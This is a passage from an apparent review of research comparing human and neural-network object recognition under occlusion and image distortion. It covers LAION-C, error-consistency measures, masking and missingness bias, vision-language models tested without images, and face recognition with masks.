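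| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short coloured strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
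| Stickers | Covers the image with small patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |

The best person and the best model were within five points of each other on the first three distortions. People still beat every model on the strongest version of vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions, including geometric shapes and stickers, the two that cover the object and should favour a visual system with feedback. The shapes hid 62% of the object at the lowest intensity and 93% at the highest, and the stickers hid between 66% and 92%.

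In 2.5 seconds of viewing, signals can make dozens of round trips between V1 and IT, and the eyes can move several times. The leading models were vision transformers, which are feed-forward, so matching or beating human accuracy on these images doesn't require feedback. People may still depend on feedback to reach their scores, and feedback might improve the models further, but LAION-C tests neither possibility.

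ResNet-50, which is also feed-forward, did worse than the average person on every distortion. The newer models closed that gap with more layers, attention and different training, but without feedback from later layers to earlier ones. If researchers had tested only networks of ResNet-50's generation, they could have attributed the gap to missing feedback.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Comparing the best model with the best person favours the models, because the researchers had dozens of models to choose from and far fewer people. Each student did two sets of five blocks, apparently with one distortion per set, so only about six students saw each distortion. The best model also changes from row to row.

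EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest overall score, at 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. It beat the best person on luminance (97.2%), geometric shapes (81.0%) and stickers (53.4%), but lost to the best person on the other three distortions. Because these scores all come from one model, the advantage under occlusion does not result only from choosing the best model for each distortion.

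The overall averages for people and models are less meaningful than the separate results because they depend on which distortions the researchers chose and how strong they made them. The six distortions don't include strong blur, on which people had kept a clear lead in the 2023 review. The researchers set the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized transformer would do no better than chance.

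The 16 categories also limit the result. Broad categories were necessary for testing people, but they make the background more useful. A model that sees only water can rule out chairs and clocks, and has a good chance of being right if it answers "fish" or "boat". It would need to see much more of the object to name the species of fish.

Li and colleagues think the models probably used the background. At the highest intensity, stickers leave almost nothing of the object visible, yet some transformers still name it. The stickers cover the object and the background equally densely, but where the background fills most of the photograph, more of it remains visible. People could also have used what was left of the background, but apparently did so less well. The researchers didn't hide the object and background separately, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

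The researchers left the original backgrounds in place in LAION-C, so the background predicts the object. If the hypothesis is right, the same models could beat people at recognizing occluded objects while depending on this shortcut.

Luminance results are harder to explain by background cues, because the checkerboard covers nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that transformers benefit from processing an image in patches, which lets them handle light and dark regions separately. Alignment between the patches and the checkerboard's squares doesn't explain the result. The checkerboard has 14 by 14 squares, which match the patches of a transformer that uses 16-pixel patches, but one such model scored only 71.4%, while the model that scored 98.6% uses 14-pixel patches.

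### What training changes under occlusion

To check that the damaged images still contained enough information, Li and colleagues trained one of their models further on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions. The model was a vision transformer that had first learned to match about two billion web images with their captions, a method called CLIP. The table gives its accuracy on the two distortions that cover the object:

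| Accuracy (%) | Before further training | After further training | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 |

Before this training, the model did worse than the average person on stickers. Afterwards, it scored almost twice as high as the best person, with the same layers and no added feedback. Its accuracy on undamaged photographs fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The result is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that a feed-forward network may fail on occluded objects because it never trained on them.

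After the extra training, the distortions were no longer new to the model, so its higher scores don't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues also suspect that it learned cues that people wouldn't use. Their figures for each intensity need caution, because the scores from before the extra training average about 12% for geometric shapes and 45% for stickers, and these averages don't match the table.

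The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the results either. EVA-G scored more than twice as high as the CLIP model on stickers, although the CLIP model had seen far more images. The first stage of EVA-G's training used about 30 million images. EVA-G learned by masked image modelling, in which a network learns to predict hidden parts of each training image. Li and colleagues suggest that this training makes models robust to occlusion.

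Results from BEiT-v2, another transformer trained by masked image modelling, only partly support this idea. Its large version scored 43.8% on stickers, above the best person, but 11.8% on geometric shapes, not far above chance. A general ability to account for whatever covers an object should have helped with both. These models also differ in size and in other parts of their training, so a controlled experiment would have to change only the training task.

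### Measuring whether mistakes match

Maniquet and colleagues compared which wrong categories people and networks chose. Error consistency instead measures how much more often two observers succeed or fail on the same images than their accuracies alone predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) explain in *Beyond accuracy* that errors provide most of the evidence about whether observers use the same method, because two observers who are nearly always right will agree on most images even if their methods differ.

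Suppose a person and a model each classify 100 images:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Person wrong | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They are both right or both wrong on 57 + 17 = 74 images, so their observed agreement is 0.74. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the images and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which gives an expected agreement of 0.56. Error consistency is

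κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.41

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same images.

The main text of the LAION-C paper gives a range of 0 to 0.4 for error consistency between models and people, though a figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. An earlier study found a similar range for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

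However, κ can't reach 1 when accuracies differ. In the example, agreement is highest if the model gets all 60 of the person's correct images right, plus 20 others. Agreement is then 0.80 and κ is about 0.55. On geometric shapes, where EVA-G scored 81.0% and the average person 34.3%, the maximum κ is only about 0.22, so a low value could simply mean that the model is much more accurate.

Pooling easy and hard images can distort κ in the other direction. Suppose two observers are each right on 95% of lightly damaged images and 15% of heavily damaged ones, with unrelated errors within each group. If the test contains equal numbers of both, κ is about 0.65, even though the observers' errors are related only because both find heavily damaged images harder. Li and colleagues compared each model with one list of all the human answers, so they appear to have pooled all intensities.

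The LAION-C results also have no human benchmark for κ. Each person saw a different set of images, so the researchers couldn't calculate how consistently two people fail on the same ones. The accuracy gap is better evidence that models and people use different information. EVA-G named 81% of the objects behind geometric shapes and the best person named 40%, so the model must be picking up information that people miss in many of the images.

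### Short views of heavily occluded objects

In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) measured how much people agreed with each other and with models. They hid parts of ImageNet photographs behind randomly placed circles, leaving between 7% and 100% of the image visible. In an online experiment, 27 people saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same images to 24 models.

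Models trained on images and text classified heavily occluded images more accurately than people did. These "vision-language" models are image classifiers that first learned from captioned pictures, not chatbots. Most models trained only on images lost accuracy steeply as more of the picture was hidden.

Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps a model infer the hidden parts. But one model trained on more than 100 million images without text also beat people. Models that learn from captions usually train on very large collections, so either the captions or the number of images could explain their success. Separating the two effects would require training models on the same images with and without captions.

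The researchers then compared the wrong categories that people and models chose. Two vision-language models agreed with people about half as much as people agreed with each other, and the other models showed little agreement. People and vision-language models made understandable mistakes, such as confusing dogs with bears. Models trained only on images often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, perhaps because the circles looked like parts of those objects.

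These results alone don't show whether people did worse because they had too little time, and the researchers acknowledge that the short viewing time probably limited people's use of context and feedback. In LAION-C, people who had 2.5 seconds also did worse than the best models under occlusion, which makes that explanation less likely. Neither study varied the viewing time while keeping the images the same, so it is unknown how much extra time would help people in these tests.

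### Mistakes on images of equal difficulty

To avoid pooling easy and hard images, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped images by how difficult people found them. They reanalysed laboratory data on 14 sets of altered images, with four people for each type and strength of distortion. They gave each combination a difficulty score:

score = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

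The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100%. On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers everyone's accuracy to 60%, a logit of 0.41, gets a score of (0.41 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −6.2. Blur and noise that are equally hard for people therefore get similar scores, even though their physical strengths have no common unit.

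The images fell into four groups by score, from about as easy as the originals to so hard that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues excluded the hardest group because guesses can't be used to compare observers' methods. They then compared 31 models with people on the moderately hard and very hard images. Their measure combined error consistency with how often a model and a person chose the same wrong category, and they divided the result by the agreement between people.

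Convolutional networks matched people's mistakes better than vision transformers did on moderately hard images, but worse on very hard ones. Under strong blur or uniform noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Averaging over all distortion strengths would have hidden this reversal, and could have favoured either architecture depending on how many very hard images were included. Vision-language models ranked near the top at both levels of difficulty.

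No model matched people as well as people matched each other. Part of that gap might come from the models' lack of feedback, but the study couldn't test this because none of the 31 models was recurrent. The feed-forward models varied widely in how closely they matched people, and Xu and colleagues couldn't tell whether these differences came from architecture or training. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on images with text.

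### The colour of the object in front

If people use the object in front to explain missing features, hiding that object's edges should make the object behind it harder to recognise. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, tested a related idea about camouflage. They drew horizontal stripes across 80 objects. The stripes were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene, and were in the same places in all three versions.

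People saw the striped picture for 150 ms, then a mask, then an unstriped picture, and decided whether both pictures showed the same kind of object. The 165 people who passed the quality checks were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with stripes in the object's colour and 85.5% with stripes in the scene's colour. Among the three kinds of stripe, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

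The older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones. Most of the transformers weakly followed the human pattern, but one, Swin, behaved more like the convolutional networks. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* (2026), an earlier conference abstract by the same team, reported little effect of colour in transformers or in newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt. The reversal therefore occurs in only some feed-forward networks.

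A black stripe may help people by making it obvious that something lies in front of the object, while a convolutional network may treat the stripe's sharp edges as features of the object. This would be consistent with explaining away, but the human effect is only about two percentage points, and the networks did a different task, choosing among 1,000 classes without being shown a second picture. The set of 80 images is also small for comparing models.

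King and colleagues' training experiment again suggests that experience matters. They trained a small ResNet on photographs with square patches covered in either black or colours taken from each image. On test images with coloured patches, it scored 61.6% after training without patches, 62.3% after training with black ones and 65.7% after training with coloured ones. Training with the kind of patch used in the test helped this feed-forward network much more than training with black patches.

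### Models released in 2026

The commercial models in LAION-C were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. They beat the best person on luminance, geometric shapes and stickers but did worse on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-4o got a sticker image wrong, it had usually named something shown on the stickers. Newer models may not share these weaknesses. A search in October 2026 found no study comparing people with models released that year on recognising objects in degraded images.

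*DistortBench* (2026) tests a related ability by asking vision-language models to name the kind of damage in an image, not the object. People recognised the over-smoothed look left by noise removal 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. But the human scores come from only three people and 256 images. The models may also still recognise objects in such images, since a network can tolerate a distortion that it can't name.

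*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asks models to predict how much accuracy they will lose as images get worse. Nearly all of the 25 open models tested predicted that they would do worse under blur and occlusion. But for nearly every model, the average loss of the other models predicted its actual loss better than its own prediction did. A person who can't make out an object may ask for a better look, but users can't rely on these models to judge when they need a clearer image.

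## Masking or removing the image to find what a model relies on

Li and colleagues didn't hide the object and the background separately, so they couldn't tell whether the best models in LAION-C used the background to name sticker-covered objects. Researchers can test this by masking parts of the input.

### Covering one region at a time

Let f(x) be a model's score for one class on an image x. The effect of patch *i* is

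effect(i) = f(x) − f(x with patch i replaced)

A large effect means the score depends heavily on that patch. A negative effect means the patch lowered the score for the class. The patch can be a small square or a whole region, such as everything inside an object's outline.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cow in a field a score of 0.96 for "cow". A researcher covers the cow, then an equal area of grass, then a random region of the same size. All the numbers here are invented:

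| Region covered | Score for "cow" | Effect | Effect beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | | |
| Cow | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Grass | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Random region (control) | 0.90 | 0.06 | |

Covering the random region lowers the score by 0.06, so covering any region of this size probably does some damage, whatever it hides. Covering the cow lowers the score by 0.09 more than that, and covering the grass by 0.56 more. A single random region may land mostly on the cow or mostly on the grass, so a careful researcher would average over many.

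The grass seems to matter about six times as much as the cow, but the ratio depends on the scale. On the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 1, the effects beyond the control are 2.86 for the grass and 0.75 for the cow, a ratio of less than four.

These numbers would show that the classifier depends on grass in this photograph. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, this dependence is a shortcut only if relying on grass fails in other conditions, such as with cows on a beach. The formula uses only the model's input and output, so it works equally well on feed-forward and recurrent models and can't be used to distinguish them.

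### Cues that can replace each other

Covering one region at a time can miss an important cue completely. In a second invented case, a classifier can recognise a cow from either its head or its body:

| Region covered | Score for "cow" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | |
| Head | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Body | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Head and body | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The classifier needs at least one of the two parts, but covering only one at a time would make both look unimportant. The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, measures how redundant the two parts are. If the classifier needed both parts, covering either would remove most of the score, and the single effects would add up to more than the joint effect.

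Testing every combination of patches is impractical. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which form 19,110 pairs and far more larger groups. Researchers therefore often cover whole meaningful regions, such as the object or the background. LIME, a widely used tool, instead covers many combinations of regions and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. But a weighted sum gives each region a single number, so it can't show that two regions can substitute for each other.

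Covering a region tests whether the model needs it when everything else is visible, while showing only that region tests whether it is enough on its own. In this example, the cow's head is enough, but the classifier doesn't need it.

### Why a black patch is not neutral

The main problem with masking is that the mask becomes part of the image. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so researchers can't delete part of an image the way they can delete a word from a sentence. They have to fill the gap with something, often black. Few training photographs contain black squares, and the squares' edges and corners can act as false features.

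In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-by-16 patches from ImageNet photographs to measure how this damaged a model's predictions. When they blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they removed. It misclassified the picture even when they removed the patches that mattered least. When they blacked out a random half of every image, which made the photographs look rather like crosswords, the model's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

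Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's answers were largely unrelated to its original ones. An effect calculated from such an image reflects both the missing region and the added black patch. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

The bias also undermines tools built on masking. When the researchers ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the regions it ranked highest agreed between colours hardly more than random rankings would. When they then blacked out the highest-ranked regions, the network's answer changed about as quickly with a random ranking as with LIME's.

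One of several partial remedies is to repeat the test with different fills. *How Far Is Too Far?*, a 2026 paper on object recognition in unusual settings, places cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise in which fine detail is weaker than coarse detail. A result that holds for all three is unlikely to come from the fill's colour. But every version keeps the cut-out's sharp outline, which could still affect the result.

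An equal-area control, like the random region in the cow example, lets us subtract the average damage caused by covering part of the image. This works only if a patch does about the same damage wherever it is placed.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner form of removal. They turn each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers. Because each token includes its patch's position and attention can work with any number of tokens, researchers can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small vision transformer kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing. When its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old one.

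Their main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. LIME's rankings for the transformer agreed perfectly across fill colours only because dropping tokens uses no fill. Removing the highest-ranked regions gives better evidence. This changed the transformer's answers sooner when the ranking came from the transformer itself than when it came from ResNet-50 or was random.

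The remaining remedy is to retrain the model on masked images. The researchers blacked out half of the patches at random during training, which made ResNet-50 much less likely to change its prediction when they later covered parts of an image. But training with missing patches may also make the network rely on more cues, so results from the retrained network may not apply to the original.

### Objects without backgrounds, and backgrounds without objects

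*Noise or Signal* (2020) applied the cow-and-grass test to a whole dataset, ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Networks trained only on backgrounds were right about 40 to 50% of the time, both on new backgrounds and on ordinary photographs. The backgrounds therefore contain usable information about the object, but this doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs uses it.

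In the same paper, networks trained on ordinary photographs from the nine classes scored 41 to 46% on one set of images with the object removed, while networks trained on all of ImageNet scored only 12 to 21%. ImageNet's larger number of classes may explain part of the difference, because backgrounds help less with telling similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog.

*Noise or Signal* also has a better-controlled test, which keeps the object and changes the background. In one set of images, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, and in the other, it comes from a photograph of a random class. Both sets are edited in the same way, so a drop in accuracy from the first to the second should reflect the mismatch between object and background. The simpler edits in *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) lack this control. They cover the object with a white patch or replace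 the background with white or a texture, and the white patch itself may affect a network's prediction.

Later work suggests that objects and backgrounds are often redundant cues. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) tests classifiers on each image at many zoom settings and counts the image as recognisable if any setting gives the right answer. By this measure, 45% of ImageNet images were recognisable from the background alone and 95.5% from the object alone. These figures add up to 140.5%, so at least 40.5% of the images must be recognisable from either part alone. For those images, covering only the object or only the background could leave the answer unchanged, as covering the cow's head or body did.

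These figures are upper limits, because choosing the best zoom requires knowing the answer. With 100 random guesses among 1,000 classes, a model would be right at least once for about 10% of images. With the whole image and the best zoom, one transformer reached 98.75%, so at most about 3% of images needed the background.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

A classifier can also be confident when most of the image is missing. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses backward selection, which removes pixels step by step and keeps those that best support the classifier's answer. It found small subsets of pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs that classifiers still labelled with at least 99% confidence.

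This confidence may come from a pattern in the remaining pixels that goes with the class throughout the dataset, or it may mean little on such strange input, as with the blacked-out flatworm. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 out of 1,024, and 10% in each ImageNet image. They trained new classifiers on these pixels alone and tested them on the pixels kept from other images. Success would mean that the pattern holds across the dataset, even if a person sees nothing there. The researchers call relying on such a pattern "overinterpretation."

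One remaining weakness is that the original classifier's prediction determined which pixels were kept, so their positions may reveal what it predicted. A new classifier could learn to infer the answer from the positions without using the colours. Training another classifier on the positions alone would show how much this matters.

### Thinning the image in a vision-language model

Researchers can remove information in more places in a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into tokens, the model converts these to the same form as word tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question. They can cover pixels before the encoder, delete tokens after it, or withhold the image.

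Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) used all of these methods in *Seeing without Looking*. Their main benchmark was POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. They first deleted image tokens at random, just before the language model. With 75% of the tokens deleted, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3 points of accuracy. The accuracy of two larger models didn't fall steadily as more tokens were deleted, and with 25% deleted it was slightly higher than with every token.

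The paper defines this ratio inconsistently. In its formula, a ratio of 0.75 means that the model keeps 75% of its tokens, but the graph's caption describes 75% removal. The caption is more likely to be right, because the text says that accuracy falls as the ratio rises. If the formula is right, the models lost 3 points with only a quarter of their tokens removed, which would be much less surprising.

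Removing even 75% of the tokens takes away less information than it seems to, because attention has mixed information from different parts of the image by the time the tokens leave the encoder. A token from the grass may therefore carry information about the cow. A footnote in the paper mentions this limitation. Jain and colleagues avoided it by dropping tokens before the transformer processed them.

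Blacking out pixels removes the information before any mixing. The table gives Lan and colleagues' results for the four models in the token test:

| Accuracy on POPE (%) | Full image | Half black | Three quarters black | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 87 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 87 | 77 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 87 | 81 | 50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 89 | 80 | 57 |

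LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 18 points with three quarters of the pixels black, six times as much as when three quarters of the image tokens were deleted. The researchers nevertheless call the results of the two tests qualitatively similar. Some of the extra loss may come from missingness bias, since black areas are unfamiliar to the model, while deleted tokens are absent from its input. The rest suggests that deleting tokens after the encoder understates how much the model needs the image.

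Lan and colleagues argue that if a model depends on fine visual detail, its accuracy should fall in proportion to the damage to the image. That expectation is too strict when the question is whether an object is present. Tang and colleagues' volunteers were relying on the image, yet they still recognised most objects when only about a third of each was visible.

### Covering or replacing the object in the question

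Lan and colleagues tested whether a model uses the object it has to find, because covering random parts of a picture doesn't show this. They took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes", located the object automatically and changed only the object. In one version they blacked out its exact shape, and in another they blacked out a rectangle around it. In a third, they used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated.

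| Share of "yes" answers (%) | Original | Shape black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

The models usually still answered "yes" when the object's exact shape was blacked out. That may be reasonable, because a black area shaped like a baseball glove is good evidence of a baseball glove. The models answered "yes" less often when a rectangle covered the object, which also removes the outline and some of the surroundings.

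Replacing the object is the most informative of the three changes because it leaves no black area and makes "no" the right answer. The exceptions are pictures that contain another object of the same kind and edits that failed. Models still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions.

The researchers also recorded a decision margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), which is zero when the model favours neither answer. The margin can change even when accuracy does not. For example, if "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a fall in the margin from 3 to 0.5 lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 62%, but the answer stays the same. The margin fell with every change to the object, so the models did use the object.

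With the object replaced, however, the margin was still further toward "yes" than it was without any image. The question was the same, so the extra support for "yes" must have come from the picture. A baseball field seems to count as evidence of a glove, much as grass counts as evidence of a cow. This shortcut is within the image, so a test that only removes the whole image can't detect it.

### Removing the image altogether

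*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading commercial models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without the images on six image or video benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with them.

That ratio includes correct guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions with images and 60% without them, a ratio of 60/80 = 75%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model's score above chance falls from 55 points to 35, or 64% of what it was. If the model gained nothing from the text and had to guess, the ratio would still be 25/80 = 31%.

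Guessing matters even more in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an October 2026 paper, because it counts the questions that at least one of five models answers correctly without the image. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, met this criterion on 46% of 4,751 questions. If all the questions had four options, five independent random guessers would meet it 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The paper's questions come from varied sources and don't all offer options, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the 46% can't be used as a measure of usable text cues. GPT-5.5 also returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions when asked without images, so we can learn little about that model from the result.

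A model can even score well by repeating one answer. A 3D reasoning benchmark from October 2026 asks thirteen kinds of question about computer-generated objects, most of them built from blocks, and three open models were also tested without the images. Their accuracy at judging whether a silhouette was symmetrical stayed at 56 to 58%, but Gemma4-31B's accuracy at judging whether any column of blocks exceeded a given height fell from 83% to 23%.

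That fall exaggerates how much the model gained from the images. The question about columns has two possible answers, and one of them is right 77% of the time. Without images, Gemma4-31B always gave the other answer, so it scored 23%. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the more common answer, so its score fell only from 90% to 77%. With images, Gemma4-31B scored 6 points above the 77% that a model would get by always giving the more common answer, and Qwen3.5-27B scored about 13 points above it. By this measure, Qwen3.5-27B gained more from the images, even though its score fell less without them.

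The same study also used a deliberately faulty multiple-choice test, in which the correct volume of an object was always the third of five options. Gemma4-31B scored 78% with the images and 100% without them. Other tasks did need the images. When the models had to count an object's colours, removing the images cut the scores of two of the three from around 50% to zero.

In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text cues in advance. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, used a language model to write four-option questions about them, and discarded questions that could be answered without the diagram. Four people then checked 300 of the diagrams. Depending on the checker, 79% to 100% of the diagrams were judged to have only questions that required looking at them.

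The researchers nevertheless found that, when given a blank image, 15 open models did better than chance on the simplest questions, which ask about elements of the diagram. They put this effect at about 15%, apparently meaning 15 points above the 25% expected from guessing. They call it a Clever Hans shortcut, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. Larger models relied on it somewhat less.

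Chi and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models' strong performance comes largely from shortcuts. The models averaged 81% on these questions with the diagrams, so if they scored about 40% with blank images, most of their accuracy above chance came from the diagrams.

### Different ways of withholding an image

The result also depends on how researchers remove the image and what they tell the model. Asadi and colleagues normally asked the questions as if an image were present, and the models often described images that didn't exist. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. They suggest that the model works differently in the two cases, but it may just answer more cautiously when told that the image is missing. Either way, an instruction to guess can make a benchmark look less vulnerable to text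 cues than it is.

Models also respond differently to a missing image and one obscured by noise. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a possible answer. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 78% and 81% of the time when heavy noise covered the image. Neither ever chose it when there was no image, even though "unknown" was then the only sensible answer.

dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, saw a similar contrast when they gave models example pictures with captions before asking for a caption of a new picture. Blacking out the example pictures changed the results little for most of the seven models. Deleting them had mixed effects, and one model did much worse, probably because it had trained on text mixed with images and a list of captions alone was unfamiliar. The black fill, which causes so much trouble in a classifier, was the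 gentler change here.

### Three explanations for a high score without the image

A high score without the image may mean that the benchmark is flawed because its text gives away the answers. It may also mean that the model ignores images, or uses them only when the text doesn't suggest an answer.

The score supports only the first explanation, because the other two concern what the model does when it has the image. Some of the answers may also come from test questions in the model's training data, since Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset raised accuracy.

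Comparing a model's answers with and without the image doesn't establish whether it relies on the image either. If both answers are right, the text and the image may be redundant, like the cow's head and body. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers by comparing the two responses, but calls the label a proxy because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image.

To check whether a benchmark requires vision, researchers can test a model that never sees the images. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) trained a text-only classifier on their own benchmark, where the task is to judge whether a caption is sarcastic about its picture. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time. The sarcastic captions came from social media and the plain descriptions from a language model, so the classifier could tell them apart by writing style. Asadi and colleagues ran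 the same kind of test on a medical benchmark and got a similar result.

To separate the other two explanations, researchers can keep the question and change the image so that the right answer changes. The questions need to include some where the text suggests an answer and some where it doesn't. "What colour is the banana?" suggests "yellow", while "Is the mug to the left of the book?" suggests nothing. The predictions for the three kinds of model are:

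| | Text suggests nothing | Image agrees with the text | Image contradicts the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores images | Guesses | Right | Wrong |
| Uses images only when it must | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Always uses images | Right | Right | Right |

Most questions in a flawed benchmark are like those in the middle column, so all three models score well. Questions whose text suggests no answer identify a model that ignores images. Identifying a model that uses images only for those questions requires an image that contradicts the answer the text suggests, such as a blue banana.

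Lan and colleagues' models scored about 50% on POPE's yes-or-no questions without images, and 94% or more with them. The text of those questions reveals little about the answers, and the models clearly use the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) provides even clearer evidence of image use. On its basic questions, six open models were right 40 to 69% of the time with the image and 5 to 9% without it.

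*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) compares ordinary questions with questions about counterintuitive pictures, like the blue banana. When noise replaced the image, models averaged about 95% on the ordinary questions and much less on the counterintuitive ones. This shows that models get much less help from the text of counterintuitive questions. Researchers would have to compare scores on the two kinds of question with the images present to show whether models use the image only when the text isn't enough.

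A higher score without the image can show that a model uses the image. In Mukhametsharip and colleagues' benchmark, three of four models did better with the picture removed. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, correctly labelled both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption for the same picture 7% of the time with the picture and 47% without it. With pictures, it called nearly every caption "not sarcastic". A model that ignored pictures would have given the same answers both times, so InternVL2.5-8B was using them, although they made its answers less accurate.

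None of these results depends on whether the vision encoder has feedback. With no image, the encoder has nothing to process, so adding feedback to it couldn't change the score. The language model takes in each word of its answer before producing the next, but in the standard design described by Lan and colleagues, it sends nothing back to the encoder. Feedback could matter when part of the image remains, for example by helping the encoder complete a half-covered object. Testing that would require comparing two versions of a model that differ only in the encoder's connections, on the same questions and the same pairs of images.

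## Evidence from systems in use: face recognition, medical imaging and driving

Companies rarely publish how their vision products work, so outsiders can't switch off a product's recurrent connections to see what they add. But testing bodies and regulators record how products fail when something hides an object or degrades its image, and these records give some idea of why.

### Faces behind masks

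When people began wearing face masks in 2020, face recognition software had to identify them without the nose and mouth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already testing such software regularly, so it could compare algorithms from before and after the change.

The test covers verification, which means checking whether two photographs show the same person. The algorithm scores how similar the faces are and accepts the pair if the score reaches a fixed threshold. It makes a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person, and a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people.

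Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020) added 65 newer ones, for a total of 152. The researchers used software to draw masks on photographs of travellers entering the United States, then compared these with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. The table combines their results with two examples of older algorithms from slides by NIST (2020):

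| Algorithms | Mask | False non-matches without mask (%) | False non-matches with mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from before mid-March 2020 | Normal height | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Another from before mid-March 2020 | Normal height | 1 | 43 |
| The most accurate by November 2020 | Up to near the eyes | 0.3 | about 5 |
| Many newer ones that do well without masks | Various | under 1 | 10 to 40 |

The highest masks hid about 70% of the face, so a 5% failure rate is impressive, but the typical algorithm did much worse. For the median newer algorithm, masks multiplied the false non-match rate by about 6 when worn below the nose, about 20 when worn normally and about 30 when they reached near the eyes.

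### Whether training or feedback brought the recovery

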